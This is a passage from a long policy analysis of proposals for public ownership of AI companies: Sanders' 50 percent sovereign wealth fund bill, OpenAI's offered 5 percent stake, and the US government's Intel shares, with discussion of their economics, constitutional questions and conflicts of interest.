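Paying employees in shares would also become more expensive. If Larkfield pays its staff $1 billion in cash, the company is worth $1 billion less, and the fund bears half of that loss. If it pays them in new shares, it must give the fund an equal number, so the fund loses nothing and the other private owners bear the whole $1 billion. The rule would also cover shares the company had promised before the law passed. AI companies could pay more in cash instead, but this would be hard for companies that are losing money.

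### Would investors still pay for new models?

The $200 million threshold would affect companies long before they reached it. A startup would owe nothing at $199 million in AI sales but half its shares at $201 million. Investors who expected a startup to be worth $10 billion after crossing the threshold would value all the private shares together at $5 billion, and would pay less for them from the beginning.

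Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would reduce investment in AI, but they think the rewards are large enough for development to continue and that the harms of AI are worse than some delay. Their argument is more plausible for the low rate they seem to have had in mind than for 50 percent. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts the end of American technology leadership. That goes too far, because the companies would keep their existing models, chips and customers. But they need new money to build their next data centers, and the matching rule makes issuing shares an expensive way to raise it.

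Norway takes a larger share of oil profits and still attracts investment, partly because it also shares the costs. An oil company there can recover most of what it spends through lower taxes or refunds. Sanders' fund would take half of the gain from new shares and pay none of the cost. The fund could instead buy its matching shares at the market price. Then Larkfield's $10 billion sale would raise $20 billion and no existing owner would lose, but taxpayers would put up half the money and could lose it.

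A company could not easily escape the law by moving its headquarters abroad. The government would generally still treat it as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new foreign parent, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. The main exception would be for companies with substantial business in the country they move to. These rules would not stop researchers from starting new companies abroad.

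### Could the fund pay everyone $1,000 a year?

According to a summary from Sanders' U.S. Senate office, paying out 5 percent of the fund's expected $7 trillion could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million people. However, the same money is also meant to help fund health care, education and housing, and whatever Congress spends on those would reduce the payments.

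Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. At this fall's investor valuations, half of the two combined would be worth about $1.4 trillion. Five percent of that is about $200 per person. The rest of the promised payment depends on including Nvidia and the AI businesses of companies such as Google and Microsoft.

The larger difficulty is turning shares into cash. For the fund to pay out $350 billion from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, because private owners would get the other half. Companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If AI companies instead paid 1 percent of their value, close to the average for large American companies, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 per person. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending too much to pay dividends even at that rate.

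The fund could also sell shares, but it is unclear how freely. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale or other disposition" of the fund's shares. This could mean that Congress cannot force the commission in charge of the fund to sell, or that payouts must stop when the cash runs out. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who designed the bill, have changed their position on sales. In the 2025 article, they wrote that the fund would not trade its shares but could borrow against them. After Sanders introduced the bill, they wrote in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could regularly sell some shares without losing its influence.

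Regular sales would reduce that influence within a decade. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30 percent after ten years. Avi-Yonah (2026), a tax law professor at the University of Michigan who sympathizes with the proposal, warns in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that sales might eventually leave no revenue. His warning is too pessimistic if AI companies keep growing, because a smaller percentage of a more valuable company can be worth as much. If share prices rose 5 percent a year, the fund could keep selling at this rate and still be worth $7 trillion. But it would lose votes whenever it sold shares to pay households.

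Borrowing against the shares would not help much either. The Treasury can already borrow more cheaply than almost anyone without collateral, and taxpayers would owe interest on the loan.

Even with cash in the fund, lawmakers would have to vote for the payments, because the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate the 5 percent. Such payments can also be cut. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

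The summary also claims that if AI companies lose value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would lose no purchase money, having paid nothing, but a fall of half in AI share prices would cut the payout from about $1,000 to about $500. The fund would be poorly diversified because it would hold shares only in AI companies, while Norway's fund owns small parts of thousands of companies in many industries. One advantage of this concentration is that the payments would be largest if AI companies grew rich by replacing workers, when households would most need the money.

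Many Americans would both lose value in their own shares and receive payments from the fund. Someone with $20,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose about $10,000 at once and need roughly ten years of full payments to recover it. Most people would lose much less, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

### Is it a tax or a taking?

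The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means market value. The government would therefore owe about $7 trillion for the shares if the courts treated the bill as a taking, and nothing if they treated it as a valid tax.

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the plan is plainly a taking. Shares are private property, he writes, and seizing half of someone's house would be a taking even if Congress called it a tax payable in land. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking when a New York law made a landlord accept a small cable box on her roof. He also points out that Sanders wants control of the companies, not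 only money. Huddleston and DeHaven agree with him in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026). All three are affiliated with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

The bill's text, which Sanders released after Somin wrote, addresses the simplest version of his objection. The government would make each company issue new shares rather than seize existing ones. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, this only dilutes the value of the existing shares. But the difference is mostly one of form, since a shareholder who keeps every share still loses half of the shares' value and half of the voting power.

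Their better argument is that Congress can tax property without compensating the owner, and that a tax need not be in cash. They cite *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tenth of oyster packers' empty shells to reseed the beds of the Chesapeake Bay. The professors argue that corporate shares, like the shells, are ordinary articles of commerce.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes this precedent much weaker. The Court held that it was a taking to require raisin growers to set aside 47 percent of their crop for the government in one year and 30 percent in the next. It distinguished the oyster case on the ground that wild oysters belonged to Maryland, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. Sanders' bill declares that AI is a "public resource", which might be an attempt to put AI companies in the position of the oyster packers.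 But Congress cannot make private property public just by describing it that way, and the argument that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge does not show that the public owned the companies' shares.

The professors themselves identify fungibility as the biggest hurdle. Something is fungible if one unit is as good as another, as with dollars or barrels of the same oil. On one reading of the Court's cases, a general demand for fungible assets is a tax, while a demand for a specific asset is a taking. Publicly traded shares are close to cash. Shares in a private company are less so, and Anthropic's Class T shares, which bring in no money, are nothing like cash. The bill is harder to defend as a tax because it requires half of every class of shares, including these.

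Other tests give mixed results. The article cites the tax scholar Ari Glogower, who finds that courts are more likely to see a taking when the government targets particular people, seeks particular property, or plans a particular use for it. The bill covers every company that meets a general definition, which favors Sanders. But it demands one kind of property, and its findings accuse "a small number of oligarchs" of theft, which the companies' lawyers would quote as evidence that it targets individuals.

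The tax could also be struck down if courts consider it a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population unless it is a tax on income. Taxes on land are the standard example of direct taxes, while taxes on an activity are generally exempt from the rule. California has about a ninth of the American population but a far larger share of the AI industry by value, so dividing this tax by population would require very different rates in different states. The bill calls the tax an excise on "AI activity" to avoid this rule. But the amount owed depends on the company's value, not on how much AI business it does, and the bill's designers acknowledge that its economic effect resembles that of a property tax. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court left open whether Congress can tax wealth without dividing the tax by population.

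Judging by existing cases, Somin is more likely than the bill's designers to be right about the outcome. Even if he is, the public could still receive a large share of AI profits. Avi-Yonah describes the economist Dean Baker's view that the corporate income tax already makes the government something like a 21 percent partner in every company, because it collects part of the profits and losses reduce what it collects later. Congress could raise that rate for AI companies and collect the tax in cash, with far less risk of losing a Takings Clause challenge. But the government would not get votes in the companies or a share of their value before they make a profit.

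### Who would vote the shares?

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The commissioners would represent or have experience in fields such as labor, investment, AI, privacy and national security. No more than four could belong to the same political party. Commissioners could not own AI shares while in office, or work for an AI company in the two years before their term or the five years after it.

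The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists, subject to Senate confirmation. Under the bill's text, the Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three. Minority party leaders would write none, although the senior minority members of five committees would be consulted. Sanders' summary nevertheless describes the lists as bipartisan. Each term would last five years and the first terms would not be staggered, so one president could appoint all seven commissioners at about the same time.

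The commission would appoint as many representatives to each company's board as its votes allowed. They would be responsible for promoting worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. An ordinary director who closed a profitable product to protect workers' jobs might face a lawsuit from shareholders. The bill would protect the fund's representatives from such lawsuits, even when their decisions hurt the company financially, and would also protect other directors when they acted for the same goals. This protection would make the public's votes more useful for safety, but it would also make the shares less attractive to private investors and so reduce the fund's value.

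### One owner of every competitor

The fund would own half of each large American AI company, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which could weaken competition. Suppose one company could cut its prices and gain $2 billion in profit, while costing its rivals $3 billion. Its other shareholders would want the cut. The fund would gain $1 billion from its half of the company but lose $1.5 billion from its halves of the rivals. If it were interested only in money, it would vote against the cut, even though customers would benefit from the lower prices.

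Economists disagree about whether shared ownership of competing companies raises prices. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that airline tickets on the average American route cost 3 to 7 percent more because the same investment firms owned shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the evidence in 2022 and found no such effect. Neither study provides much evidence about an owner with half of every company, since the investment firms typically held far smaller stakes.

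Sanders' commissioners would have weaker reasons than a private owner to keep prices high, because they would not keep the profits and would have a duty to promote fair competition. They would still have some reason to do so, since higher profits would mean larger payments to voters. The bill's main safeguard bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, "the competitive conduct of such companies".

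This rule could prevent the commission from getting every developer to delay its next release if a dangerous new capability appeared, which might be one of the most valuable things it could do. A developer that waited alone would lose customers to the others, so a common delay would be much easier to sustain. But release dates are an important part of how these companies compete, and voting for the same delay at all of them would coordinate their conduct. The rule also restricts only how the commission uses its rights as a shareholder, so representatives on rival boards could still tell it about each company's prices and plans.

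### Could the president fire the commissioners?

The bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down a clause with the same wording. The case began when Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC without accusing them of any of the three. Six justices held that the president must be able to fire officials who exercise executive power, and that the FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, deciding cases and filing lawsuits.

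Sanders' commission would do none of these things. It would vote shares and manage investments, much as a state pension board does. Its defenders could argue that it lacks executive power, since the Court declined to define the limits of that power and noted that not every office Congress creates has it. That argument is not strong, because the commission would be part of the Treasury, manage federal property and use its votes to make companies pursue goals set by Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court considers an agency to be exercising executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

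Bearer-Friend and Polcz liken the commission to the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day. But the Court based that exception on the history of central banking since the First Bank of the United States, and a new AI fund has no such history. The Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to buy back government debt, may be a closer match. The majority in *Slaughter* concluded that the president could remove its members from that role.

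If a court struck down the removal clause, it would probably leave the rest of the law in place, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. A president could then fire any commissioner who resisted, and in effect direct half the votes at every major American AI company. The bill sets no quorum, so four allies of the president might keep voting the shares after the other three were fired. Somin asks Sanders' supporters whether they would want someone like Trump to have this power, and after *Slaughter* they cannot rely on the removal clause to prevent that.

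Congress could add protections that do not depend on limiting the president's power to fire commissioners, such as the quorums and supermajority votes that the Congressional Research Service mentions. If the commission needed five of its seven votes to act, at least one commissioner from outside the largest party would have to agree. A president could still block action by firing commissioners, but could not use the shares with the support of only one party. Avi-Yonah would prefer a golden share to the bill's ordinary voting rights, because he thinks control matters more than revenue. A golden share would avoid taking half of each company, but Congress would still have to decide who could use the veto and whether the president could fire them.

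## What would a donated 5 percent stake be worth?

A gift of 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation, or about $183 for each person in the United States. A fund that distributed 5 percent of its value each year could pay each person about $9 annually. The owners would voluntarily give up a tenth of what Sanders' bill would take from them.

### From a public wealth fund to 5 percent

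*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's policy paper from April, called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including those who own no investments, but OpenAI did not offer any shares in the paper. The fund could "invest in diversified, long-term assets" and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI wrote that policymakers and AI companies "should work together to determine how best to seed the Fund", but gave no target size, contribution rate or plan for who would run it. The paper also raised the possibility of higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, so OpenAI was not presenting the fund as a substitute for taxes.

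The Financial Times made the 5 percent figure public in July. According to Ziady, Altman and other OpenAI executives had suggested that each leading American developer put 5 percent of its equity into a fund like the one Alaska finances with oil revenue. Altman had discussed the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and had also spoken to Sanders, according to Reuters' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026).

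The July plan would start the fund with shares in a few AI developers, making it riskier than the diversified fund in the April paper. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes aggressive price cuts at OpenAI. If developers keep undercutting each other, most of the gains from AI could go to the businesses that use the models and to those businesses' customers. A diversified fund would share in some of those gains, which a fund holding only developers' shares would miss. The managers could diversify by gradually selling the donated shares and buying others, but only if the terms of the gift allowed it.

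### Which terms are still open?

The reported offer does not specify whether the shares would carry votes. Votes would give the government little control over OpenAI, because a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. Even without votes, the government could ask to inspect some of the company's records, as any shareholder in a Delaware company can for a proper purpose.

Other developers have shown little interest. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coldly to the idea in June. Trump's claim that he was already talking to the companies about a partnership surprised several of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

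Some of these companies would also find it legally harder to give shares away. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, and their shareholders could sue if the directors gave away 5 percent of the company. Congress could protect the directors by requiring the contribution, but the companies could then challenge it as a taking.

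Congress would probably have to act even if every company volunteered its shares. Federal law lets the Treasury accept shares as a gift only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt. Holding the shares in a new fund would need different legal authority, and the Constitution bars the government from paying money out of the Treasury unless Congress appropriates it. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, told Semafor that the idea of government stakes was a "head-scratcher".

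### Children's accounts or a wealth fund?

Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. According to Semafor, Bessent wanted to use them to fund Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. They had not decided when Semafor reported this in June.

One advantage of the accounts is that they are already open. They launched on July 4, and the government puts $1,000 into one for every child born from 2025 through 2028. Bogage (2026) reported that both corporations and individuals can donate shares to them. However, *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (U.S. Treasury, 2026) describes a process that covers only publicly traded stock, and OpenAI has put off listing its shares until 2027.

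A second obstacle is that, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out, the accounts can hold only index funds, which own small parts of many companies. Unless Congress changed this rule, someone would presumably have to sell the OpenAI shares and buy index funds with the money. The children would then own a little of Nvidia and Google along with banks and supermarkets. That would be safer for them, but it would weaken the link to AI that is the reason for the gift.

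Dividing $62.5 billion equally among the country's roughly 73 million children would give each about $860. A newborn's share would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years if it earned 6 percent a year. A parent who lost a job to AI in the meantime would receive nothing, whereas a wealth fund could pay adults from the start and also pay people born after the companies gave the shares. But the money in an account belongs to a particular child, so a later Congress would find it harder to take back than a yearly payment from a fund.

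Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, but the administration dropped an earlier plan for one in 2025 because of concerns about the national debt. Those concerns are reasonable. If the government sold the OpenAI shares to repay debt at 4 percent interest, it would save $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 per resident, without the risk of holding shares in a single technology company. Lutnick has also discussed a "national and economic security fund" to hold investments that Japan and South Korea promised in trade deals. If the AI shares went into a fund like that, households might never receive a payment from them.

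### How much would each person get?

The table divides the value of the shares among about 342 million residents and assumes the fund pays out 5 percent of its value each year.

| Who gives 5 percent | Value of the shares | Per resident | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| OpenAI, at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
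| OpenAI and Anthropic, with Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $137.5 billion | $402 | $20 |
| All the large AI companies in Sanders' estimate | $700 billion | $2,047 | $102 |

Bearer-Friend and Polcz value the 50 percent stake that Sanders' bill would take at $7 trillion. A tenth of that, shown in the last row, is probably too high for OpenAI's plan, which would cover only leading AI companies, not suppliers such as Nvidia. Google, Meta and SpaceX would also have to decide whether to give 5 percent of their whole company or only of their AI business.

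The fund could not expect dividends to cover even the $9 payment. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he did not expect normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

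The fund would therefore have to sell about $3.1 billion of OpenAI shares a year. Private investors could probably absorb that, since they were putting $15 billion to $20 billion into the company this fall. They would be much less likely to buy the whole $62.5 billion at once without a large discount.

The companies donating 5 percent stakes would have to be worth about $137 trillion together for those stakes to pay everyone $1,000 a year. That is roughly ten times the value implied by Sanders' estimate and more than the American stock market is worth today. AI companies might become that valuable if their products replaced most human work, but many households would then have lost far more than $1,000 a year in wages.

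*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that either the expected success is hype and the shares will disappoint, or it is real and 5 percent will not cover the damage. This is a good argument against relying on the shares to replace lost wages, but a weaker one for turning them down, because $9 a year is better than nothing if the government gives up nothing in return.

### Would a tax raise more?

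Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a taxable profit of $50 billion in one year. At the federal rate of 21 percent it pays $10.5 billion in tax, which leaves $39.5 billion for its shareholders. If Larkfield distributes all of that $39.5 billion, a 5 percent stake brings the government almost $2 billion on top of the tax.

Raising Larkfield's tax rate from 21 to 25 percent would bring in about as much as a 5 percent stake. Returning to 35 percent, the top rate until 2017, would bring in an extra $7 billion, as much as a stake of nearly 18 percent. A modest tax increase can therefore raise as much as a 5 percent stake when the company is already profitable.

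The stake does better than a profits tax when a company's value rises long before its profits do. If the government had received 5 percent of OpenAI in March, the stake would have gained almost $20 billion on paper by November. OpenAI had adjusted operating losses of $21 billion in the second and third quarters, so a profits tax would probably have raised nothing.

Taking shares can also give the government part of the gains that other taxes miss. An American investor owes capital gains tax only after selling, and heirs can avoid tax on gains from before they inherited. Foreign investors generally owe no American tax when they sell shares in an American company. If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, every existing owner would bear part of the cost, including the Emirati investors who joined its latest funding round.

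The government would also share in any fall in OpenAI's value. OpenAI first hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics, but lowered its target as investors worried about spending on AI infrastructure. A 5 percent stake would be worth $7.5 billion less at a valuation of $1.25 trillion than at $1.4 trillion. If the company then fell to half of that $1.25 trillion, the stake would lose about $31 billion more.

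Futurism objects to tying the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts when the government could expand unemployment insurance or a basic income. That would be a serious problem if the fund replaced those programs, but OpenAI's paper proposes it alongside unemployment and wage insurance that would expand automatically when the labor market weakened. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues for wider ownership because, as machines do more of the work, income will go to whoever owns them. But a tax on the owners could pay for the same benefits, and it could also cover companies that grew rich by using AI without developing any.

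Some critics would tax the use of AI directly. Axios mentions a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots. OpenAI now takes in about $40 billion a year, so a tax of about 8 percent on its revenue would raise the same $3.1 billion as the yearly share sales. The government would receive the money at once, and the amount would not depend on the share price. However, OpenAI would have to raise its prices or lose more money.

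### Did Anthropic propose a wealth fund too?

Anthropic has listed a wealth fund as a possibility but has not proposed one. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with different measures for unemployment at about 5 percent, at about 10 percent, and above any level on record.

Anthropic's main proposal for the mildest case is to give every American a capital account. Congress would make the existing children's accounts permanent and extend them first to young adults starting work and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic also wants lawmakers to allow more ways to fund the accounts, "including with equity in AI companies", though it doesn't offer a percentage of its own shares. It wants to start before unemployment rises because investments need time to grow, and it concedes that the accounts would not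 help people who lose their jobs soon.

Anthropic mentions the wealth fund only in its section on the worst case, where it writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It lists AI sovereign wealth funds as one candidate, along with basic income and partial worker ownership of AI companies. Its options for raising money include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, charges on AI use, and "digital dividends" funded by taxes on the digital sector. Axios's statement in July that Anthropic had supported policies similar to OpenAI's was true of the accounts but not of the 5 percent gift.

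Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, he argues that governments may need to support a large part of the workforce for a long time if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. He suggests paying for this with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and describes universal capital accounts as another option. He expects fast growth to provide enough to tax.

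Taxes suit Amodei's scenario better than a small donated stake does, because the government could raise them as unemployment grew. They also cost Anthropic nothing until Congress passes them. The company has promised $350 million of its own money for policy research and a fellowship program, but 5 percent of its expected value would be $75 billion, more than 200 times as much.

### Goodwill or a first step?

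Investors who spoke to Axios thought OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win the administration's favor. The *FT* (2026) also suggested that a stake could help secure good relations with the government and soften the political backlash against AI.

Whether goodwill is worth $62.5 billion to OpenAI's owners depends on what they fear. The sum exceeds the company's annual revenue at its current pace, but a gift of shares would use none of the cash OpenAI needs for computers and staff. A law like Sanders' would cost the owners $625 billion, so the gift would be worth making if it lowered the chance of such a law by about ten percentage points. The bill has little chance in the current Congress, so the gift looks more like insurance against a future Congress. The administration's goodwill could also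 be valuable much sooner, because the same officials influence when OpenAI can release its models.

The case for accepting the gift as a first step, whatever OpenAI's motives, is that it would force Congress to decide who manages the shares, who votes them and who gets paid. Those rules would then be in place if AI companies later became far more valuable. Alaska's fund also started small. A holding can grow quickly: the government's Intel shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July, less than a year after it took them, although other chip stocks had also soared.

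But Alaska's constitution requires the state to keep adding oil money to its fund, while OpenAI has offered a single contribution. The Fulcrum warns that a one-time gift would run out after ten years and let AI executives claim they had tried to help. A fund that sold a tenth of its original shares each year would be empty by then. A fund that paid out only its earnings would last much longer, but the payments would be small.

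The Fulcrum proposes instead that the government keep selling ten-year Treasury notes and invest the proceeds. That would enlarge the fund, but taxpayers would lose money whenever the investments earned less than the interest on the notes. Requiring each developer to add a fraction of a percent of its shares every year would make the fund grow without borrowing. Companies would find this harder to accept, though, because 5 percent would no longer be all they would have to give.

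## What happens when a government both owns shares in AI companies and regulates them?

A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would have a financial reason to regulate it leniently. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November. If officials delayed a model they thought dangerous and investors cut that valuation by 4 percent, or $50 billion, the government's shares would lose $2.5 billion in value. Axios pointed out this conflict when OpenAI's offer became public, because the White House was then deciding when the company could release its strongest models.

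The same shares could make officials harsher toward OpenAI's rivals. If officials held back an Anthropic model, some of its customers would probably go to OpenAI, which would raise the value of the government's shares. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that regulators may hesitate to enforce rules that hurt a company the government partly owns, and that purchasing officials may favor its products. Their warning is a prediction, and most of the evidence for or against it comes from other industries.

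The federal government spends $2.5 billion about every three hours. That amount would matter less to the Treasury than to a fund manager whom Congress judges by the share price, or to a president who has promised households a payment.

The government already faces a weaker form of this conflict because it owns shares in Intel. On December 4, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales were about 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter, partly because GPT-6.2 had started slowly. Chip stocks fell, and Intel closed down 7.2 percent, according to the German market report *Intel Aktie* (2026). The government's holding lost almost $2 billion in value that day, though a poor jobs report may have contributed to the drop.

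### Does tax revenue already create this conflict?

Even without owning shares, governments profit from the companies they regulate by taxing them. If OpenAI eventually pays the full federal rate of 21 percent, the Treasury will get $21 for every $79 of profit left to shareholders. A delay that cost shareholders $50 billion in expected profit would cost the Treasury about $13 billion in expected tax, roughly five times the $2.5 billion it would lose on a 5 percent stake.

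However, the government collects tax on profits from every profitable company. If OpenAI's customers moved to Google during the delay, Google would pay more tax and the Treasury might lose little, but the government's OpenAI shares would still lose value. Lost tax is also spread over many years and hard to attribute to one decision, while a fall in the share price is visible the same day.

If the government took a 5 percent stake in every large developer, it would lose much of its reason to favor one over another. It would still have a reason to protect them all from startups in which it held no shares, or from free models that anyone could download.

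### Could the government keep its shares separate from its rules?

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is close to a passive investor. The central bank manages it, and it may hold at most 10 percent of the voting shares in any listed company. On average it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. It votes its shares, but it invests for financial return rather than control. It also cannot invest in Norway, so Norwegian regulators rarely make decisions about companies in the fund. An American fund that held shares in American AI companies would lack this separation between owner and regulator.

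Even small shareholdings can influence lawmakers. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusion rules for the country's sovereign wealth fund during a review, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. The rules governed what the fund could own, not how those companies behaved, but Norway relaxed them partly because following them could have hurt returns.

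Separating ownership from regulation would currently be harder in Washington. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, controls exports of AI chips and houses the federal center that tests AI models. If it also received OpenAI's shares, the commerce secretary would be responsible for both the value of those shares and the testing of OpenAI's models.

Senator Sanders wants the public's shares to let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). A stake with half the votes might allow this, but one with 5 percent would not. A golden share could also block a release. But a shareholder can veto a decision without explaining it, while a regulator usually has to give reasons that a court can review. The case for a shareholder's veto is therefore strongest where Congress has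 given no regulator the power to stop a dangerous model. David Sacks, by contrast, warns of a "corporate-government fusion" in which officials would control what AI tells people.

### Intel: a passive stake with an active owner

In the Intel deal, the government received shares in exchange for money it had mostly promised already. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay the company $8.87 billion, with $5.7 billion from CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, just under 10 percent of the company, at an average price of $20.47. About 159 million of those shares went into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrived.

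The government took its Intel shares to make money. It got no board seat and must vote with Intel's directors, except on proposals that would break the agreement or damage the company's relationship with the government. It also received warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business. The warrants were meant to discourage Intel from selling its factories.

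The investment has done well so far, with large swings:

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, price in the deal | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| June 22, 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| December 4, 2026 | $58.51 | $25.4 billion |

The June price comes from Morningstar's *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026). The values include all the escrowed shares, some of which the government may never receive. On October 30, the day of that report, the holding was down by more than $11 billion at one point. A safety regulator with a similar stake in an AI developer could expect news of comparable losses during a dispute over a model.

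*Trump in talks for government to take 10% stake in Intel* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that Lutnick promised not to meddle in Intel. Officials nevertheless worked to make the investment succeed. Advisor Perspectives' *Apple is Giving Intel's Turnaround Some Momentum* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick personally promoted Intel to Nvidia, SpaceX and Apple. According to CTech, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked Trump at a meeting in summer 2025 not to put a 100 percent tariff on imported chips, and Trump and Lutnick urged him to use Intel's factories. Cook got relief from the tariff and committed Apple to working with Intel.

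This is good evidence of favoritism but weaker evidence that the shares caused it. The administration already wanted more chips made in America before it owned any Intel shares, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has denied that Trump was involved in Nvidia's deal with Intel. But a rival chipmaker seeking Apple's business would have had to compete with Intel, which was partly owned by the same government that set Apple's tariffs.

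Intel also consulted the government about a major decision, even though the government's stake was passive on paper. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Lutnick before the company announced a $15 billion share sale. Lutnick approved, although the government's percentage would fall because it did not buy any of the new shares. A company might consult its largest shareholder in any case, but the government, unlike an ordinary shareholder, can change chip tariffs if it dislikes the company's answer.

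Under the deal, Commerce also treated most of Intel's obligations under the original grant agreement as discharged. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, a summary of an investigation by Fortune, adds that Intel was freed from terms that might have required it to return an earlier $2.2 billion. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Intel got the money without meaningful conditions. The government loosened Intel's obligations in exchange for shares, but this is not an example of a regulator ignoring a violation.

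### How voluntary was the Intel deal?

Court documents suggest that Intel's directors had reason to fear refusing the deal. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarizes WIRED's account of them. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The minutes record that the directors found the proposed financial terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later. Earlier that month, Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign.

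The documents come from a lawsuit by Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder. In his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in March on behalf of the company, he alleges extortion and names Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants. Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

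The dispute matters for offers of AI shares because the government could press a developer in the same way. It decides on the developer's contracts, chip exports and, increasingly, model releases. OpenAI itself proposed that the government take a stake in it, but other developers might find it hard to refuse once one company had agreed. Intel also warned its shareholders about the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company. It added that foreign governments might impose subsidy rules on it, and it makes 76 percent of its sales outside the United States.

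State ownership could even bring a company harsher treatment. In *Intel's Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy*, the journalist Michael Shapiro reports a lawyer's concern that the US patent office, which has doubts about patent challenges by companies under government influence, might extend those doubts to Intel.

### MP Materials and US Steel

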